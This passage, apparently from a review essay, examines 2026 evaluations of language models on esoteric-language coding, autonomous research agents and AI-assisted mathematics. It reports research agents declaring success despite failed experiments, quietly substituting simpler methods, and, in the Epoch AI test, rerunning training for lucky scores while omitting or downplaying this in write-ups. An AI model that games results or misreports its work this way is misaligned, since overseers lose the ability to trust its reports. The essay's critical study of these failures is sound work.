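Programmers who discussed the March results online offered the simpler explanation that these languages are hard by design. One programmer expected to score about as badly as the models, asked whether that also proved a reliance on memorisation, and wanted a test in a real but unpopular language, such as Ada or Odin. Another replied that some people can write complete Brainfuck programs, so one person's inability to do so proves nothing.

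Sharma and Chopra addressed the question of difficulty in their May revision. One of them had written working solutions to most of the problems, using only an interpreter and the documentation that the models received. They also argued that difficulty alone could not explain the low scores, since models do well at olympiad mathematics and at programming in Rust, which has less training data than Python.

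The handwritten solutions show that the tasks are possible, but the authors reported no human baseline, so we don't know how an ordinary programmer would do. The other arguments are weaker. Rust has far more public code than Brainfuck and is far more convenient to write, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. A model could also be excellent at olympiad problems and still miscount a row of several hundred plus signs.

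I think the ban on generators is the best evidence, and it mostly favours the critics. GPT-5.4 solved 79 Brainfuck problems with a generator, but only 29 when it had to write the code directly. It understood both the language and the problems, so most of the 50 extra failures probably came from the bookkeeping. The models in March also had to write code directly, with far fewer chances to test it. The Whitespace results are even clearer. Models told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks kept adding visible text, and all of them scored zero. In June, Opus first wrote an 84-line Python tool to produce the invisible characters, then solved all 80 problems.

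A better control would be a newly invented language with ordinary variables and loops. If models did well in it but badly in an equally new language as awkward as Brainfuck, the main problem would be awkwardness. If they did badly in both, the main problem would be unfamiliarity. One online commenter suggested inventing languages for this purpose, and Sharma and colleagues list a similar experiment as future work.

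### Whether a generator counts as transfer

A sceptic could say that using generators avoids the test. The agent does most of its thinking in Python, which is abundant in its training data, and Brainfuck is only the output. Even the idea of a generator might come from that data, since programmers have published compilers that produce Brainfuck.

But a generator works only if its author gets the rules of Brainfuck right. An agent that knows Python still has to look up or remember how to copy a Brainfuck cell without erasing it, or how to print a three-digit number one character at a time, and then combine such details into thousands of characters that run correctly. A sensible person would also write a generator, since most programmers already write in a convenient language and let a compiler produce the machine instructions. A generator also does one of the things Sharma and Chopra had said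 success would require, "mapping novel syntax to known semantics".

So this looks like real transfer, although the conditions were favourable. The agents had an exact description of each language and an interpreter that immediately showed what their code did. Many unfamiliar tasks offer neither. The agents' findings stayed in their files, and each new session started with an empty workspace, so the study doesn't show continual learning. It also doesn't measure how much data the models needed to become good programmers.

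Language models went from failing nearly all of these problems to solving nearly all of them in three months, with better models and tools but no new kind of system. This is strong evidence against treating the March scores as a fundamental limit of language models. Each company's stronger model also adapted much better than its smaller ones. This fits the view that scaling improves the ability to adapt, but the models may differ in training as well as size.

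GPT-5.4 solved all but one of the 320 problems, so the test in this form can measure almost no further progress. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems every six months, starting in November 2026, and possibly new languages.

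## Testing whether language models can do research on their own

An agent that writes Brainfuck can run its program and see at once whether the output is right, but researchers first have to decide what is worth testing, and may work for weeks before they find out that the test was a bad one. Lossfunk lists how to speed up science with AI among its open questions. In January 2026, two of its researchers, Dhruv Trehan (the first author) and Paras Chopra, reported on how much of the work language models could do alone. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four machine-learning projects that they handed to a group of AI agents.

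### From idea to paper

Trehan and Chopra wanted to see how far the models could get with basic tools and little help. They divided the work among six agents, which all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. An idea agent combined two published papers into a research idea.
2. A hypothesis agent turned the idea into claims that an experiment could refute.
3. A planning agent wrote step-by-step instructions for the experiments.
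4. An evaluation agent checked whether the results were valid and really tested the hypothesis.
5. A revision agent decided what to change after a failure.
6. An outlining agent planned the paper.

Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the code for the experiments and later expanded the outline into a full paper. The agents shared a folder of files, and each chose which ones to read.

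People still stepped in quite often. They chose the research areas and the final four ideas, after discussing three of those ideas with the researchers who wrote the source papers. They ended most of the failed experiments themselves instead of leaving the decision to the revision agent. They also adjusted prompts during experiments and edited the paper in two rounds with Claude Code, the second to tone down its claims.

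Three of the four projects failed. The fourth was about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The idea agent proposed that a jailbreak makes this training conflict with the model's tendency to follow instructions, so the model's answers to the same prompt should vary widely in meaning. A detector based on this idea missed 85–98% of harmful prompts. The revision agent then changed the project from promoting the detector to explaining why it failed, which is probably the most impressive step in the study. The explanation was that well-trained models tend to refuse in nearly the same words, and the detector wrongly treats this consistency as a sign that the prompt is harmless.

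Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the resulting paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions. A human reviewer and two AI reviewers rated it just good enough to accept. A third AI reviewer strongly recommended it and found no significant weaknesses.

So a project led mostly by models can produce a sound, modest negative result. But Trehan and Chopra picked this idea because it looked easiest to carry out, and a person had to notice faulty outputs and statistically insignificant results that the agents missed. On the conference's checklist, they credited AI with at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing, which seems generous.

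### Six ways to fail

Trehan and Chopra identified six recurring problems:

- The models reverted to defaults from their training data. A project on cooperation in the card game Hanabi needed an up-to-date software library, but the coding model kept going back to an old one from DeepMind that nobody maintains any more.
- They drifted to simpler methods. Another project was supposed to join a world model to a planner that searches through possible futures. Training was so slow that less than 1% of the steps finished in an hour, so Claude Code dropped the search and substituted a standard method.
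- They lost track of earlier decisions. The coding agent made up new settings for experiments instead of looking up the ones in the plan, and people then struggled to work out what conditions it had used.
- They declared success despite failure. The first drafts of the jailbreak paper emphasised good news even though some of the outputs behind them were useless.
- They lacked domain knowledge. The Hanabi idea came from a misreading of another paper's plans for future work. Its authors wanted players to adapt their signals to public observations or tasks, not to complete strangers.
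- They showed weak judgement in experimental design. The planning project compared two methods in FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. Both methods avoided almost every fall, so the comparison could not favour either.

These problems overlap, and one often led to another, as in a project to improve Dreamer, a forerunner of Dreamer 4. Dreamer normally learns its world model by compressing an image and trying to reconstruct every pixel. The idea agent proposed comparing the original and reconstructed images through a separate vision-language model's representations of them, so that training would favor meaningful features. A reconstruction of a robot's pirouette, for instance, might get most pixels right and still miss what makes the movement graceful. One researcher whose work had inspired the idea replied that they had tried something similar early on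 and that it could lose fine details needed for control, but Trehan and Chopra went ahead with the idea.

The plan was already flawed because it called for training on fixed recordings of random actions, but Dreamer needs to collect new experience as it improves. Claude Code also rewrote Dreamer in a different software framework because the instructions mentioned modern machine-learning practices. The new version mishandled image sizes and could not handle the continuous movements the task required. It also received zeros in place of the real rewards, so the part of Dreamer that estimates how well things are going had nothing to learn from. A single command also kept the new training signal from reaching the part of the network it was meant to train.

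The rebuilt Dreamer performed 95% below published results even before the proposed improvement was added. The evaluation agent concluded that a "broken experimental setup" had hidden any signal, so the project never tested its idea.

Most of these were programming mistakes that a stronger model might avoid. Training on fixed recordings was a more serious error, because the experiment would have failed even with flawless code. The evaluation agent recognised the problems, but only after the work was over.

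### What papers leave out

Trehan and Chopra mainly blame the training data. Published papers present the version that worked and leave out the failed attempts and the practical knowledge that experienced researchers take for granted. Their bibliographies list the work that researchers cited, but not the work they read and rejected. Trehan and Chopra quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found GPT-5 Pro overconfident in existing methods and noted that mathematicians rarely write down why an obvious strategy fails. Trehan and Chopra suspect that the models' habit of declaring success comes from training on human feedback, which rewards models for being agreeable.

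Their remedy is to have experts do research with language models on platforms that record the whole process, including failures. Developers could then use the records to train smaller models for particular parts of scientific work, using reinforcement learning and clear marking criteria. This proposal extends current methods and is very different from the "orthogonal directions" that Chopra recommended to India three months later.

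The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training a model on such records. It also leaves sample efficiency an open question, because a model might need records of many thousands of projects to learn what a doctoral student learns from a few.

The evidence is limited in other ways too. Trehan and Chopra tried only four ideas, all in machine learning, with one or two runs of each. They changed the system along the way without controlled comparisons, so they can't tell which changes helped the jailbreak project succeed, or whether that project was simply easier. They identified the six problems by observation and did not measure how often each occurred.

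Their models also soon became outdated. Trehan and Chopra cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the best systems of November 2025 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes, succeeding half the time. By May 2026, the figure had reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026).

### Mathematics in 2026

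The January paper also quoted the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who thought a language model was not yet likely to come up with the main idea for solving a difficult problem. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements in which this number grows at least as fast as n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that ε can be larger than 0.014.

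Gowers was one of the nine mathematicians who checked and shortened the proof. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues write that the proof relies crucially on ideas people had already developed. A column for the Mathematical Association of America credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and applying known approaches until one worked. Lossfunk's agents had lacked that persistence.

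In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) traces the problem to work by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. The conjecture said that if a map is defined by polynomials, and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then other polynomials can undo the map. Mathematicians can verify a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. Monash Lens noted in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that this one was short enough for other mathematicians to check easily, although Alpöge had not yet explained how he prompted the model.

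On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its expected pattern. He and Claude had written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof has 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and running it through several independent checkers.

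Alpöge guided Claude's search and credits the model with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. An earlier attempt at Anthropic went rather like the Lossfunk projects. When a team told Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis, it quickly gave up and turned to a similar-sounding question, according to Scientific American.

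These results refute any strong claim that language models can't contribute important ideas to hard problems. They also weaken the argument from missing records, because mathematicians' failed attempts are still scarce in the literature, yet models now succeed at problems that defeated generations of mathematicians. This may be because a model with a reliable way to check its answers can produce its own failed attempts and learn from them.

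### Agents that do AI research

Two later evaluations are closer to what Trehan and Chopra attempted. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers had spent months on the same questions. They graded the agents' papers on a scale of 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

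The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty GPU setups. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors. Lossfunk's study is most out of date on engineering.

The agents' judgement was still poor. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other was looking for a way to detect when a model's data had changed. After several quick failures, it argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

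Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading work written by AI. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But when the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a different test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol's method, which apparently copied older techniques, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable's method brought no improvement.

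Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had behaved better, abandoning attractive claims when the evidence went against them. So the tendency to declare success varies with the model or the task.

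Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. But Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast and expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

### Why a reliable check matters

In mathematics, a model's success can be checked exactly. Lean rejects a faulty proof however convincing it looks, whereas a faulty experiment can still produce numbers. Somebody then has to notice that the numbers are meaningless, as with Lossfunk's broken version of Dreamer.

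This can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch's task had a score too. But each training run was expensive, which gave the agents fewer chances to learn, and its score depended partly on luck, so they could mistake noise for progress. Agents do better when they can test many small changes against a fixed target. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks in which agents beat human experts, including one on training small, GPT-2-level models. Success there may not carry over to larger systems. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a similar task, and the company isn't strongly convinced that the methods the models found would be useful in real training.

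Mathematicians had also chosen the famous problems and stated them precisely. Lauren Williams of Harvard told The Washington Post (2026) that it is a misconception that mathematicians just pull conjectures from a box and try to prove them. Before the Riemann proof, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that his company's model Astra was not "posing interesting new conjectures" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that models can find new ideas, but much weaker evidence that they can choose good questions or recognise a badly designed experiment.

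It is less clear how much that weakness will slow AI research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving well-defined scores.

Chopra does not appear to have commented publicly on the mathematical results or on either evaluation. In January, he and Trehan expected experts to stay involved in steering and checking AI's scientific work. The Riemann proof fits that expectation well, and better than OpenAI's single-prompt results do.

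Their proposal to train models on scientific judgement depends on a grader that can tell good research from bad. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues noticed many of the flaws that the human experts did. If such reviewers are reliable, developers could use existing methods to train research agents against them. But both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.
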